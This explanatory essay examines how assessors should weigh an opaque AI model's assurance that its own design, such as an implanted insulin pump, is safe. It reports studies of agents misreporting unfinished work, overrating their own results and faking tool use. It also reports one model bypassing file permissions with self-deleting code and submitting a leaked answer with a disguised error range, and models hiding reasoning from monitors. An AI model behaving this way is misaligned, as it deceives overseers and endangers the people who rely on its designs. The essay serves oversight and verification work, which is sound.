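# AI-designed technology: what an opaque model's assurance of safety is worth, and how to verify the design

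## What an assessor needs to know before starting

AI models now design technology themselves as well as helping people design it. They lay out circuits, shape mechanical parts, write control software and propose scientific instruments, and they can also produce the calculations and reports that normally accompany a design. Some of these designs have reached official reviewers. *Closed-loop AI achieves certifiable engineering design* (2026) describes an AI system that designed a floating foundation for a 20-megawatt wind turbine. The China Classification Society, which certifies ships and offshore structures, gave the design Approval in Principle, an early-stage endorsement.

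A model that can generate a design can also generate the sentence "this design is safe", and the sentence may well be true. Someone still has to decide whether to build the design and let people use it. That person or body is the *assessor*, such as a regulator or a chief engineer. The assessor's signature carries legal weight, but as Tan (2026) points out in *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering*, a recorded human acceptance gives a design authority without making it correct. The assessor therefore needs evidence to support the signature. *2026 Roadmap on Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning for Smart Manufacturing* (2026) lists verification among four scientific obstacles to using AI in engineering, because physics-based checks exist for some designs but are often not sufficient by themselves, and human verification is difficult.

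### Two kinds of opacity

The term "black box", often applied to AI-designed technology, conflates two problems that need different remedies. The first is an *opaque model*, an AI whose actual reasons for an output people cannot reliably read. The second is an *opaque design*, a product whose workings experts cannot explain even though they can inspect every dimension or line of code.

Opaque models and opaque designs can each occur without the other. Arlt, Duan and colleagues (2024), in *Meta-Designing Quantum Experiments with Language Models*, trained a language model on 56 million randomly generated examples to design quantum-optics experiments, which combine sources of photon pairs so that the photons emerge in a chosen joint state. The model has about 133 million parameters, and nobody can tell from them why it produces a particular design. However, its output is a short Python program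 meant to generate the right experimental layout for any number of photons, much as a few lines of code can draw a polygon with any number of sides. When the program works, a physicist can read its loop, see which building block repeats and work out why the construction succeeds. For 6 of the 20 families of states that the team tried, the program stayed correct beyond the three examples it had to match, and two of those six constructions were new to physics.

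Krenn, Drori and Adhikari (2023), in *Digital Discovery of interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors*, show the reverse. Their search program, Urania, adjusts the mirrors, lasers and distances in a simulated detector of gravitational waves (tiny distortions of space) and keeps the changes that raise its sensitivity. At its core is a standard optimization algorithm, and anyone with the background can follow each step. After roughly 1.5 million hours of processor time, Urania had found 50 layouts that outperformed the best human design, even after the team had tuned that design for the same task. Many of them arrange the lasers and mirrors quite differently from the standard design. The paper simplifies and explains three. The team published all 50 in a public catalogue, partly in the hope that other physicists will find tricks in them that nobody has yet identified. Reading the algorithm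 doesn't help with this, because it shows how the program found a layout but doesn't explain the physics that makes the layout work.

The hardest case combines the two, and engineers have already met it in AI-designed wireless chips that nobody can explain. Lee, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Academia x Industry*, write that chip reviewers normally trace the designer's rationale and compare the circuit with known ones, but that neither method works when an AI agent produces a working circuit that follows no recognizable pattern. They also report that students and designers sometimes cannot explain why an AI-generated solution works. That may be a less serious problem, since an explanation might exist that the person has not done the work to find. An assessor should check whether this is the case before treating a design as opaque.

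*AI to Learn 2.0* (2026), a framework for judging AI-assisted work, allows people to use opaque AI for exploring, drafting and coding, as long as the final product doesn't depend on that opacity. One way to test this is to ask whether people could still examine, maintain and defend the design if the model disappeared tomorrow. If they could, the design doesn't depend on the model's opacity.

### The insulin pump

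The following example and its numbers are invented. A company asks an opaque model to design the valve and dosing software for an implanted insulin pump for people with diabetes. Insulin lowers blood sugar, and a large enough overdose kills. The model returns a complete drawing of the valve, the software's source code, and a statement that the pump is safe. A programmer can follow the code, but the valve has a branching internal channel that controls the flow very well in simulation, and nobody at the company can explain why that shape works.

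The target is fewer than one fatal overdose per 100 million pump-hours, which engineers write as 10^-8 per hour. A year has about 8,766 hours, so the target comes to about one death per 11,000 patient-years (a patient-year is one patient wearing the pump for one year). Among 100,000 wearers, a pump that only just reached the target would kill about nine people a year. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) gives rates of 10^-9 per hour for aircraft and 10^-7 for cars, so the pump's target falls between the two.

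In the United States, eCFR's *Quality Management System Regulation* (2024) sets the quality rules for a real pump of this kind. It counts any person who designs a finished device as a manufacturer, including firms that only develop its specification. It also imposes formal design-and-development requirements on every device in the two higher regulatory classes. The wording does not allow a model to be the responsible party, so a company that adopts the model's valve is as responsible for it as if its own staff had designed it.

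### What the terms mean

The word "assurance" has two senses here, and confusing them does harm. The model's assurance is the statement, supplied with the drawings, that the design is safe. In engineering, assurance is the work of building justified confidence in a system, which Bloomfield and Rushby analyse into claims, evidence, and the argument that connects them. In these terms, the model's statement is a claim, and it has no evidence behind it unless somebody supplies some.

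It is also a poor claim because "safe" is too vague. A proper *safety claim* specifies a harm, the maximum rate at which it may occur, and the conditions under which that limit holds. For the pump, the harm is a fatal overdose, the maximum rate is 10^-8 per hour, and the conditions would include who wears the pump and which insulin goes into it.

A *specification* turns the claim into written requirements that people can check a design against, such as that the valve closes if the power fails, or that the software never commands more than a set dose in any hour. *Verification* checks the design against those requirements by proof, calculation, review or test. *Validation* checks whether the specification is the right one. ERA's *Validation* (ERA is the European Union's railway agency) reproduces an international standard that requires objective evidence that the requirements for a specific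 intended use have been fulfilled. A pump can pass verification and still fail validation. Even if its software obeys the specification, an hourly limit that protects a heavy adult could kill a child, or an adult who has just run ten kilometres and skipped dinner.

Automated design makes this gap more dangerous, because a strong search will settle on designs that satisfy what people wrote but not what they meant if those designs score best. Krenn and colleagues scored each detector's sensitivity at 100 separate frequencies across the band that interested them. With fewer, Urania found what they call "pathological solutions", which placed very narrow resonances exactly at the frequencies where the program computed the score. Those layouts satisfied the specification as written but not its purpose, which was a detector that works across the whole band. Similarly, in the quantum experiments,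 some programs reproduced the three example states perfectly and then gave the wrong state at the next size up.

In *Correctness, confidence, and context*, Shaw (2026) explains why such gaps are hard to close. She traces a chain from a need in the world, to the requirement that describes it, to the specification of a machine, to the code. Getting from requirement to specification is especially difficult because it takes knowledge of both the world and the machine, and much of that knowledge is never written down. Shaw once visited a chemical plant that had just moved its monitoring into a central control room. Control had not improved as much as the company expected, because experienced operators used to notice trouble early from a new smell or a changed sound as they walked the floor. Similarly, a nurse may know that patients miss refill appointments over the holidays, but the pump's specification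 may not mention it.

People can also draw a system's boundary too narrowly. Shaw recalls that in July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a flawed configuration file that caused outages on 8.5 million Windows systems. The company had validated its code months earlier but treated the new file as only data. In the pump, the table that converts insulin concentration into valve movements needs checking as much as the code that reads it.

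Tan formally distinguishes whether a checker correctly applies the written rule from whether that rule is faithful to the real requirement. A perfect checker settles only the first question. Tan's trial, a structural analysis of a section of wing spar (the main beam inside a wing), shows how demanding even that question can be. An AI-generated program for drawing the part passed all 23 automatic checks at the first attempt. Later calculations gave favourable stresses, but the trial did not record every stress criterion as a pass. Some went to an engineer for judgement because there was too little evidence that the answer would hold steady on a finer simulation grid. A favourable result does not verify a design unless someone has shown that the calculation behind it is adequate.

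All of this evidence goes into a *safety case*, a structured argument that a system is safe for a stated use. The UK Ministry of Defence's ASEMS guidance, *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024), requires the case to be "compelling, comprehensible and valid". Comprehensibility is the difficult requirement for AI-designed technology, because ten thousand pages of correct derivation would fail it if no person could follow them.

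*Residual risk* is the risk that remains after the design, the checks and the limits on use have reduced it. For a pump exactly at its target, it is the nine deaths a year among 100,000 wearers, and someone with the authority to accept that risk must do so knowingly. Shaw argues that the confidence required to accept it should rise with the consequences of failure and with the degree of automation, because automation removes the human who might have noticed a problem and intervened. The pump is at the extreme on both counts, since an overdose can kill and the device doses its wearer during sleep.

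### Two routes to trust

Assessors have always been able to gain confidence in a design by evaluating the designer or by checking the design itself, and with human engineers they rarely need to separate the two. They can ask an engineer why a valve has a particular shape, consider the answer, and look at the engineer's record with earlier valves. They can also check the valve's design directly by proof, calculation and test.

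An opaque model weakens the first route where it is most useful, because nobody can reliably read the model's reasons. Hence the argument that a safety claim deserves only as much trust as the assessor's access to the reasoning behind it allows. An assessor can still count how many of the model's earlier designs turned out to be sound, but this record provides limited evidence. By Tan's arithmetic, 299 accepted outputs with none bad justify 95% confidence that fewer than 1 in 100 are bad, and getting below 1 in 1,000 takes 2,995. The outputs must be independent, of the same kind and from the same version of the model, so an updated model needs a new record. Tan offers no such guarantee for a one-off design with no meaningful population behind it, which the pump's valve appears to be. The record also measures the share of designs that are bad, not the rate of deaths per hour. A good record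 is a reason to take a design seriously, but it is far too weak to establish a figure of 10^-8.

The second route does not depend on who or what designed the valve. Tan treats the generator as a black box. If the check is sound without relying on trust in the generator, only designs that satisfy the written rule pass, however unreliable the generator is. Bloomfield and Rushby likewise hold that the origin of an AI-generated design does not matter if assured tools verify it. But they note that a design can be too original for the tools. A flow simulator that engineers have validated on hundreds of ordinary valves could still be wrong about a branching channel that resembles none of them.

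How much people must understand a design before trusting it is less settled. In a later position paper, *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) argue that testing is not enough and that people need to know how a system works, how it fails and why it has its critical properties. They are writing about systems that contain AI, and they advise surrounding the AI with external checks instead of trying to make the AI itself trustworthy. Applied to an AI designer, this advice favours the second route. But their requirement that people understand the system also applies to the finished design, and an opaque design cannot meet it.

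So the second route almost completely solves the problem of an opaque model, but it solves the problem of an opaque design only for properties that somebody can check without an explanation of how the design works. For the pump, a programmer can verify that the software never exceeds its hourly limit, and a technician can measure the valve's flow at every pressure it will operate under. It is much harder to predict whether the channel will clog or crack in its ninth year, because nobody knows which features of its shape keep it working, and therefore which kind of wear would stop it.

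### The order of work

An assessor will normally use both routes, starting with whatever is easiest to examine. If the evidence runs out at any step, Tan's rule is to reject the design, switch to a fallback declared in advance, or refer the matter to someone with the authority to decide, but never to approve the design by default.

1. Decide how much weight the model's own assurance deserves.
2. Examine whatever reasoning the model supplies, for leads and for warning signs.
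3. Write down the safety claim, and judge whether anyone can check this design against it.
4. Run any formal proof through a proof checker, a small program that accepts or rejects a proof step by step.
5. Check the physical parts by calculation and expert review.
6. Test the device that the factory has actually built.
7. Make sure that the checkers are unlikely to share the model's mistakes, or one another's.
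8. Approve the technology, limit its use, or refuse it.

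## Weighing the model's own assurance

The insulin pump comes with the model's assurance that it is safe. An assessor will read this assurance first because doing so takes no effort. The argument below is that it should change the assessor's mind very little.

1. A statement that a design is safe is evidence of safety only if the model would have been less likely to make it about an unsafe design.
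2. An assessor can find out whether that is so by examining the grounds for the statement, or from a record of how the model's statements about comparable designs turned out.
3. Nobody can reliably read an opaque model's grounds.
4. A novel design has no comparable predecessors, so it has no relevant record.
5. An assessor who faces a novel design from an opaque model therefore cannot tell whether the statement is evidence of safety, and should give it little weight.

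Premise 1 matters most, and it isn't specific to AI. A buyer learns nothing about a particular car from a dealer who calls every car on the lot reliable, even if the dealer is right about most of them. Researchers can test safety cases in a similar way using confirmation theory, the formal study of how strongly evidence supports a claim. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) reports one such test of a Google DeepMind argument that an AI lacked certain dangerous abilities. The argument relied on results from stand-in tasks, which only weakly confirmed the claims that mattered, such as that the AI lacked the stealth of a top human expert.

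Premise 4 is a matter of degree. The pump's branching valve is unlike anything engineers have built, but its dosing software probably resembles much existing software, so a record of the model's earlier code would be some evidence about that part of the design. The conclusion is also only that an assessor cannot tell whether the model's assurance is evidence, not that the assurance is worthless.

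### The pump by Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule turns "little weight" into a number. It gives the probability of a claim after some new evidence, and it needs three inputs: how probable the claim was beforehand, how often the evidence turns up when the claim is true, and how often it turns up when the claim is false. For the pump,

P(safe, given that the model vouches) = P(vouches if safe) × P(safe) ÷ [P(vouches if safe) × P(safe) + P(vouches if unsafe) × P(unsafe)].

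Suppose that 90% of designs like this one are safe, meaning that they meet the pump's target. Suppose also that the model vouches for 99% of the safe designs and for 80% of the unsafe ones. Compare it with an outside check that passes 95% of safe designs and 5% of unsafe ones. All these numbers are invented. Among 1,000 such designs, 900 are safe and 100 are not, and the results come out like this:

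| | Of 900 safe designs | Of 100 unsafe designs | Safe share of those approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model vouches for | 891 | 80 | 891 of 971, about 92% |
| The outside check passes | 855 | 5 | 855 of 860, about 99.4% |

The model's approval raises the assessor's confidence that a design is safe from 90% to about 92%, while passing the check raises it from 90% to about 99.4%. The check fails 45 safe designs and the model only 9, but the check is still much better evidence because it passes so few unsafe ones. The strength of the evidence depends on the ratio between the approval rates for safe and unsafe designs, called the likelihood ratio. It is 99 to 80 for the model, or about 1.24, and 95 to 5 for the check, or 19. For the model's approval to raise the assessor's confidence from 90% to 99.9% on its own, the model would have to approve fewer than 1 in 100 unsafe designs.

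Once a design has passed a check, the model's assurance adds little. If the model and the check err independently, which an assessor should not assume, the assurance raises the probability that the design is safe from 99.4% to about 99.5%.

A refusal to vouch is much more informative than an assurance. On these numbers, the model declines to vouch for 29 designs, of which 20 are unsafe, so a refusal lowers the probability of safety from 90% to 31%. That makes the question worth asking, but only if the model can deliver a design without vouching for it. A model that keeps revising until it judges the design safe will attach an assurance to everything it delivers, safe or unsafe, so the assurance adds no information. The revisions may well have improved the pump, but any such improvement belongs in the starting figure of 90%.

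In practice the assessor doesn't know the 80% figure. An assessor who has no idea how often the model vouches for unsafe designs, and treats every rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely, should use the average, 50%. The assurance then raises the probability that the pump meets its safety target from 90% to about 94.7%, which still leaves about 1 chance in 19 that it kills more people than the target allows. Recent studies of AI agents suggest that 50% is too low.

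### What agents report about their own work

An agent here is an AI model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a file reader or a command line, and then reports what it did. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) gave twelve models five reviewing jobs, including vetting a collection of mathematical proofs and deciding whether a payments service was ready for release. Each model attempted each job 20 times, except that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused three jobs, which left 1,140 runs. The documents were always short enough for the model to read in full. The team compared each final report with the log of what the agent had opened, and credited the agent with reading a file if even one distinctive line of it appeared there.

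Even by that lenient standard, agents left at least one file unread in 67.9% of runs. In 52.8% of these incomplete runs, the agent explicitly and falsely claimed to have reviewed everything. In another 27.5%, its report did not mention the gap, and in only about a fifth did it admit the gap. The share of incomplete runs with misleading reports ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6-luna, and within the Claude and GPT families the more capable models did no better.

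The counts allow the same calculation as for the pump. Agents covered every file in 366 runs, and 622 of the 774 incomplete runs ended in a report with no caveat. Even if all 366 complete runs also ended without a caveat, seeing no caveat would raise the probability of a complete review only from 32% to 37%. The likelihood ratio would be about 1.24, nearly the same as the pump's, so the invented 80% is a fair guess.

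The false reports also hid real problems. The team had planted defects in the documents, and runs that falsely claimed completeness missed 58% of them, against 32% for runs that opened every file. These rates come from only five scenarios. The team made them demanding because simpler ones didn't reliably produce the behaviour, and tuned them mainly against Claude Opus, which may have biased the results against that model. But the scenarios do resemble safety assessments in that they involve long, tedious reviews.

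Agents also make false reports during ordinary work. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) checked 435 reports against session logs, taking one report per session from SWE-chat, a public collection of coding sessions that developers had agreed to share. It found at least one claim that the logs contradicted or did not support in 162 reports (37.24%), and two or more in 100. Of a separate set of 339 claims that agents had withdrawn or corrected after users challenged them, 69.3% overstated what the work had achieved.

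In most of these cases, the agent did not invent work. One agent said a plug-in should start normally, based on a 19-millisecond test against a stand-in for the real program. When the user tried the real program, it hung. Another agent reported its fix as "deployed and healthy" when the healthy result came from an older version of the software. Similar errors could occur with the pump. A valve might have passed its test with water instead of insulin, or a good test report might apply to last month's drawing.

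*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, by Transluce, a research group that studies AI behaviour, found a much lower rate in the same collection, with severe overselling in 1.8% of 4,788 SWE-chat sessions. The rate was 0.1% in 3,627 sessions from Transluce's own staff. These results are compatible with the 37% from Yang and colleagues, who counted any unsupported claim in a report. Transluce counted only cases that were blatant or had serious consequences, such as untested code going live, and designed its method to avoid false alarms. The 37% is the better guide to whether an assessor can accept a report unchecked. The 1.8% suggests that most false claims in software do limited damage, at least while a developer is there to notice them.

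*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analysed 20,574 coding sessions and found that inaccurate self-reporting made up 22.58% of misalignment episodes, or about 3,600 of 16,118. An episode was counted only if a developer visibly objected to something the agent had done. The percentage is not the share of sessions that contained a false report, since one session can contain several episodes, nor is it the share of reports that were false. The count also omits false reports that developers believed, because those developers had no reason to object.

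Tang and colleagues also found that misalignment became rarer per developer message between February 2025 and April 2026, while inaccurate self-reporting made up a growing share of the misalignment that remained. That growth was not statistically significant within either of the two kinds of coding tool they compared, so it is weak evidence of a trend. Part of their data also comes from SWE-chat, so an assessor should not treat their study, the 37% and the 1.8% as three independent findings.

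Scientific papers written by AI agents provide evidence closer to an engineering report, because most of their claims are measurements. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) studied a benchmark in which nine agents each attempted fifteen open problems in fields such as plasma physics and materials science. An AI judge passed only 21 of the 135 resulting papers for integrity. The team then traced 256 numbers from 18 papers by hand. Of these, 211 were reported results, and 53 of those results lacked proper support. The agent's files did contain 47 of the 53 numbers, but as values for something else. One paper credited its proposed method with the comparison method's score, and another presented a figure that matched only the recorded duration of a step.

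Searching the agent's files for the reported number usually misses this kind of error. That check accepted 87–95% of the unsupported numbers, because they did appear in the files. For the pump, an assessor who finds the valve's reported flow rate in the simulation output still doesn't know which valve it describes. The sample can't show how common such errors are, because the team deliberately drew extra numbers that its automatic checker had already certified. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra passed the integrity test on 11 of its 15 papers, while six of the nine agents passed on none. GPT-6 Astra was also the judge, so it graded its own papers. A second judge, Claude Opus 5.5, regraded 30 papers and passed twice as many, but it also ranked OpenAI's agents first. Newer models may be getting better at this, but a general figure for "AI agents" would hide any improvement.

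The smallest study, Lei and Lei's *PASS Is a Claim, Not an Observation* (2026), re-checked ten announcements in which an agent on a software platform had declared a repair complete. Four failed a check that the repair was in the file the agent had named. Two of those repairs seemed to be in another file, one was in a folder outside the search, and Lei and Lei could not reproduce the fourth failure. With ten cases, the 95% confidence interval for the pass rate runs from 26% to 88%, and Lei and Lei operate both the platform and the agent. The study illustrates how to re-check such claims but provides almost no evidence of how often they are false.

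### From coding reports to safety verdicts

Most of these studies test whether an agent described its work truthfully. A safety verdict is a judgement about whether the work is good enough, and an agent can describe its work truthfully and still be wrong about the result. The agents that opened every file still missed about a third of the planted defects.

*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing a model's verdict. Agents were shown a finished code repair, written by an agent built on the same model, and asked how likely it was to be correct. Across 100 tasks, agents using GPT-5.2-Codex gave an average estimate of 73%, but only 35% of the repairs worked. Agents using Gemini 3 Pro overestimated by more, and those using Claude Opus 4.5 by nearly as much. The agents could also barely tell good repairs from bad, scoring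 between 0.51 and 0.58 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect sorting. Under ordinary review, 72% of estimates for failed repairs were at least 70%, again close to the pump's 80%.

All three models are now about a year old, and some newer ones do better on some tasks. In *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol's average confidence matched its accuracy to within 0.1 percentage points. But in *AgentTime* (2026), the same model sometimes rated its own programs in the mid-90s when they scored below 50% on hidden tests. And in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), it gave almost all its answers to research questions 90 to 100% confidence, while Claude Fable 5's confidence varied more. A model can evidently be well calibrated on portraits and badly calibrated on its own programs, and neither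 result is much evidence of how it would judge a valve.

A model's predictions about novel problems are the closest comparison to its assurance about a novel design. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) asked a model to estimate its chances of solving 87 open mathematical problems and then to attempt them. Its average estimate was 62%, but it solved about 10%. It was better at ranking the problems, scoring 0.71 on the same scale from coin-tossing to perfect sorting. A company with ten candidate valves could reasonably use scores like these to decide which to examine first, but it could not use them as probabilities.

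There are reasons to expect a model's safety verdicts to be less reliable than its coding reports. A developer can run a program and find out within minutes whether a claim about it is true, and training can use the same tests to penalise false claims. Nobody can run a pump for 11,000 patient-years to grade one training answer. Smyth and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that training rewards work that only looks finished when the grader can't tell the difference. They cite OpenAI, which attributed false claims by its earlier model o3 to graders that had rewarded attempts that looked successful.

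In the customer-service trials in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026), agents that failed at airline and retail tasks claimed success 45% and 48% of the time. In telecom tasks, where a simulated customer could check the result independently, the figure was 3%. The drop is striking, but only one setting allowed such checks, and it differed from the others in other ways too. Advani also excluded two agent designs from a second test because they reported success every time they finished, whatever had happened. Their reports have a likelihood ratio of exactly 1, so they give no evidence of whether the task succeeded. *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science* (2026) found a similar problem in data analysis when it tested whether an AI supervisor could predict how often a repeated analysis would give a more positive answer. The correlation between prediction and reality was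 0.34 when the data contained a real effect and 0.18 when there was nothing to find.

However, many coding reports are quick summaries at the end of a job, whereas an assessor can ask directly for a safety verdict and word the request more effectively. When Kaddour and colleagues told the reviewing agents to hunt for bugs instead of judging correctness, confident estimates for failed repairs fell from 72% to 45%. For one failed repair, the ordinary reviewer saw a plausible one-line change and gave it 85%, while the bug-hunting reviewer noticed that a later step would discard the new information and gave it 25%. For GPT-5.2-Codex, though, the new instruction lowered every estimate by about the same amount, so the estimates were no better at separating good repairs from bad ones. The other two models improved, but the gains were not statistically significant.

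Agents tend to report success when they have failed, often enough that their reports carry little information. That tendency applies to the pump, though the exact rates do not. An assessor can still use the bug-hunting approach by asking the model how its pump could kill someone instead of whether the pump is safe.

### Experts, medicines and track records

People often act on expert judgement they can't follow. Patients who agree to an operation can rarely assess the surgeon's reasons, and a chief engineer may accept a metallurgist's opinion without being able to reconstruct the reasoning behind it. If that is sensible, it seems unfair to demand more of a model.

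The comparison exposes a gap in premise 2, because an assessor can draw confidence from the speaker's circumstances as well as from grounds and a record. Examiners have watched the surgeon work, colleagues can question the metallurgist and follow the answer, and a court can hold either of them responsible when something goes wrong. These checks make a human expert less likely to vouch for something unsafe, as premise 1 requires. A model has no licence to lose, but the company that adopts its valve is legally responsible, so the company's signature carries some of this weight if the company has done more than forward the model's assurance. If the model's developer agreed to pay compensation for every death, that would also give the assessor some reason to think the developer had screened the assurances.

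Human experts don't always report their work faithfully either. Alfaqeeh and colleagues cite an automated check of about 250,000 statistical results in psychology, which found at least one inconsistency in about half the papers. An expert's assurance is worth more than a model's more because other people can question, check and punish the expert than because the expert is more accurate. When no one can do that, a confident stranger's assurance also deserves little weight.

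Medicines raise a different difficulty, because millions of people sensibly take drugs that nobody can fully explain. Doctors have prescribed lithium for bipolar disorder for more than half a century without a settled account of how it works. General anaesthetics have been in use even longer, and how they work is also unsettled.

Regulators judge a medicine by trials, in which some patients receive the drug and others do not, and by later reports from patients, rather than by its inventor's assurance. That evidence would be just as good if the inventor had said nothing. The example therefore shows that an assessor can accept an opaque design, but it doesn't support accepting an opaque model's word that a design is safe.

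Trials also cover only the conditions that somebody thought to include. A German company began selling thalidomide in 1957 as an unusually safe sedative. Nobody had adequately tested it in pregnancy, and more than 10,000 children were born with severe damage. The pump's unexplained valve could also fail under untested conditions, such as a child's smaller doses or a ninth year of wear. Rare harms are hard to detect even under the conditions a trial does include. Among 1,000 patients wearing the pump for a year, a pump exactly at its target would cause 0.09 deaths on average, so the trial would most likely record no deaths from the pump, and the result would most likely be the same for a pump several times worse.

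In principle, a long enough track record could make insight into the model's reasons unnecessary, and premise 2 allows for this. If a model had assessed thousands of valves that were then implanted, and nearly all the unsafe ones were valves it had not rated safe, its rating would be good evidence about the next ordinary valve, even if people knew little about the reasons behind it.

A correction based on a model's past assurances may not work for the next unusual valve or the next version of the model. In *AgentTime*, Claude Opus 4.8 overrated its programs by about 20 points on average. Its successor, Opus 5, usually underrated its own, typically by more than 10 points. An assessor who subtracted 20 points from the older model's scores would have made the newer model's estimates worse by applying the same correction.

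A company can build a more relevant record by having the model make predictions about this particular design. In *AI agents can redesign engineering parts* (2026), the agent had to predict measurable quantities before each simulation, including the largest strain in the part and the location of the most heavily loaded points. The pump company could likewise ask the model to predict the flow through each trial valve at several pressures, then have a technician measure it. A few weeks of this would yield dozens of scored predictions about branching channels. These would show whether the model can predict how the valve behaves when it is working, but not whether it can predict a rare, fatal failure.

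Relying on a model's record also means assuming that the model will behave the same way in the next case. Smyth and colleagues warn that models may behave differently when they infer that someone is testing them. They also cite an analysis by the AI evaluation organisation METR of an incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of the software company Hugging Face while trying to cheat on a test. At least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts contained clear evidence of faked tool use, apparently because the agents expected the scorer to read the transcripts. If a model can tell which of its statements people will check, a perfect record on those statements doesn't show how it behaves on the rest. People can check the pump's flow rate this month, but it will be years before they can check its rate of fatal overdoses.

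### How far the argument holds

An assurance of safety is worth as much as the assessor's reason to think the model would not have given it for an unsafe design. This view is more defensible than the thesis that a safety claim is only as trustworthy as the assessor's access to the reasoning behind it. Access is one way to learn whether an assurance tracks safety, but a relevant record or a speaker with something to lose can partly replace it. For a new kind of valve from an opaque model, the assessor's reason is currently very weak, and a shift of a few percentage points in confidence that the valve is safe is about right.

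The thesis also concerns the assurance, not the design. If an assessor discounts the model's assurance, the probability that the pump is safe stays at 90% on the invented figures. Rejecting every such design because the assurance is weak evidence would discard 900 safe designs for every 1,000 rejected. Measurements and proofs that don't depend on the model's honesty can still raise the probability above 90%.

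An assessor who can read the argument for a design's safety still has to check whether it is sound. If an AI model wrote the argument, the assessor also has to check whether it matches the reasoning that produced the model's verdict.

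## Examining the model's reasoning

How well an assessor can compare the model's argument with the reasoning behind its verdict depends on what the assessor can see. The assessor may see only the answer, or also a justification the model writes afterwards, the reasoning it writes while working, its internal activations (the numbers its network computes on the way to each word), or the record of its training. The company can get a justification in a minute by asking the model for one. Normally, only the model's developer has access to the activations and training records.

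### Answers and justifications

An assessor who sees only the model's answer can still check the valve and the software directly, but can't see how the model reached the design, such as how many valves it discarded, whether any simulation ended in a crack, or whether it tuned the channel to quirks of the simulator.

The next step is to ask the model why the valve works. Suppose its explanation is that the side branches absorb pressure pulses. An engineer can build a valve with the branches blocked and see whether the flow becomes unsteady. If it does, the explanation has some support and the design is less opaque. Whether the explanation is correct doesn't depend on whether pressure pulses had anything to do with how the model arrived at the branches.

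The origin matters when the assessor wants to know what the justification leaves out. In *Accountable partial understanding*, Dykstra (2026) warns that plausible explanations can become substitutes for evidence. One of the paper's three running examples is an AI-mediated update to an insulin delivery system. Human colleagues say "I don't know" and hedge in ways that others learn to interpret, but Dykstra argues that AI systems write about as fluently whether or not they have a sound basis.

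A justification can also be true and still omit the important part. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026), the company's report on its tests of that model, describes an early version that lacked permission to edit some files. The model got around the restriction with code that disabled itself after running, and explained in a code comment that this kept later file comparisons clean. The reason was plausible, but the clean-up also hid what the model had done. Similarly, the pump's designer might explain that it simulated the valve at 37 °C because that is body temperature, without mentioning that the valve stuck at 40 °C, which a wearer with a fever could reach.

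### Reasoning written during the work

Many current models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. It sometimes contains information that the answer omits. The forum post *Is Gemini 3 Scheming in the Wild?* describes an agent, built from an official Google tutorial, that received an unexpected response from one of its tools. In its written reasoning, the agent identified the rule that applied and a way to comply, but it then broke the rule and hid this from the user.

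The Mythos Preview card has an example closer to engineering. Another early version was told not to read certain database records, because they held the answer to its task. It came across the answer anyway when it accidentally searched too broadly. It wrote that the error range should look "tight but not implausibly tight", widened the range, and submitted the leaked number without disclosing the leak. Anyone who saw only the answer would have taken it for a careful estimate.

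Reading the model's chain of thought from designing the pump could reveal a failed simulation or an assumption about which insulin the wearer uses. The assessor should also ask for the log of simulations and commands, because it shows what the model ran, regardless of what it wrote in its reasoning. The combined record may be too long for a person to read. It is typical to have one frontier model review another's actions and reasoning, according to *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI).

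However, the written reasoning may not be what produced the answer. A network does a great deal of computation for every word it writes, but only the word is visible. Training usually rewards the final answer, so the written reasoning only needs to help the model reach answers that score well, and it doesn't have to be complete or true. *Position* (2025), a paper revised in June 2026, argues that even calling this text "reasoning" or "thinking" is dangerous, because it encourages people to believe the text shows how the model reached its answer.

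*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) measured how often a model's written reasoning includes what influenced its answer. The researchers asked models the same questions with and without a hint at the answer, and picked out the cases where the hint changed the answer. A faithful account would mention the hint in all of these cases, but it appeared in Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning in 25% of them and in DeepSeek R1's in 39%.

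Those models are old now. The newest measurements cover two abilities that would let a model keep its reasoning out of what it writes. One is solving problems without written working. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) presents AISI's tests of models before release, and 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, gives the figures. Without written working, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, compared with a limit of about 6 minutes for models AISI had tested earlier.

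The other ability is controlling what goes into the text. AISI instructed models to leave specified content out of their reasoning. Recent models did this better than earlier ones, though they still had difficulty sustaining it over tens of thousands of words. The test measures only what models can do when instructed, and AISI gives no figure for how often they do it in ordinary use. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro controls its written reasoning better than any current model, but that nobody knew this at its release because the benchmark didn't exist yet.

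Both abilities will probably grow. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that models reason better without writing when their initial training has made them better at predicting text, and that some changes to their architecture have the same effect. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, can increase its control over its written reasoning, as can training on text that other models wrote. The two abilities are imperfect measures of how easy a model is to monitor, but OpenAI concludes that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor by reading their reasoning. OpenAI had earlier described models' reasoning as generally easy to monitor. TNW (2026) reported that by September 2026, GPT-6 Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessor's when the model tried to evade oversight.

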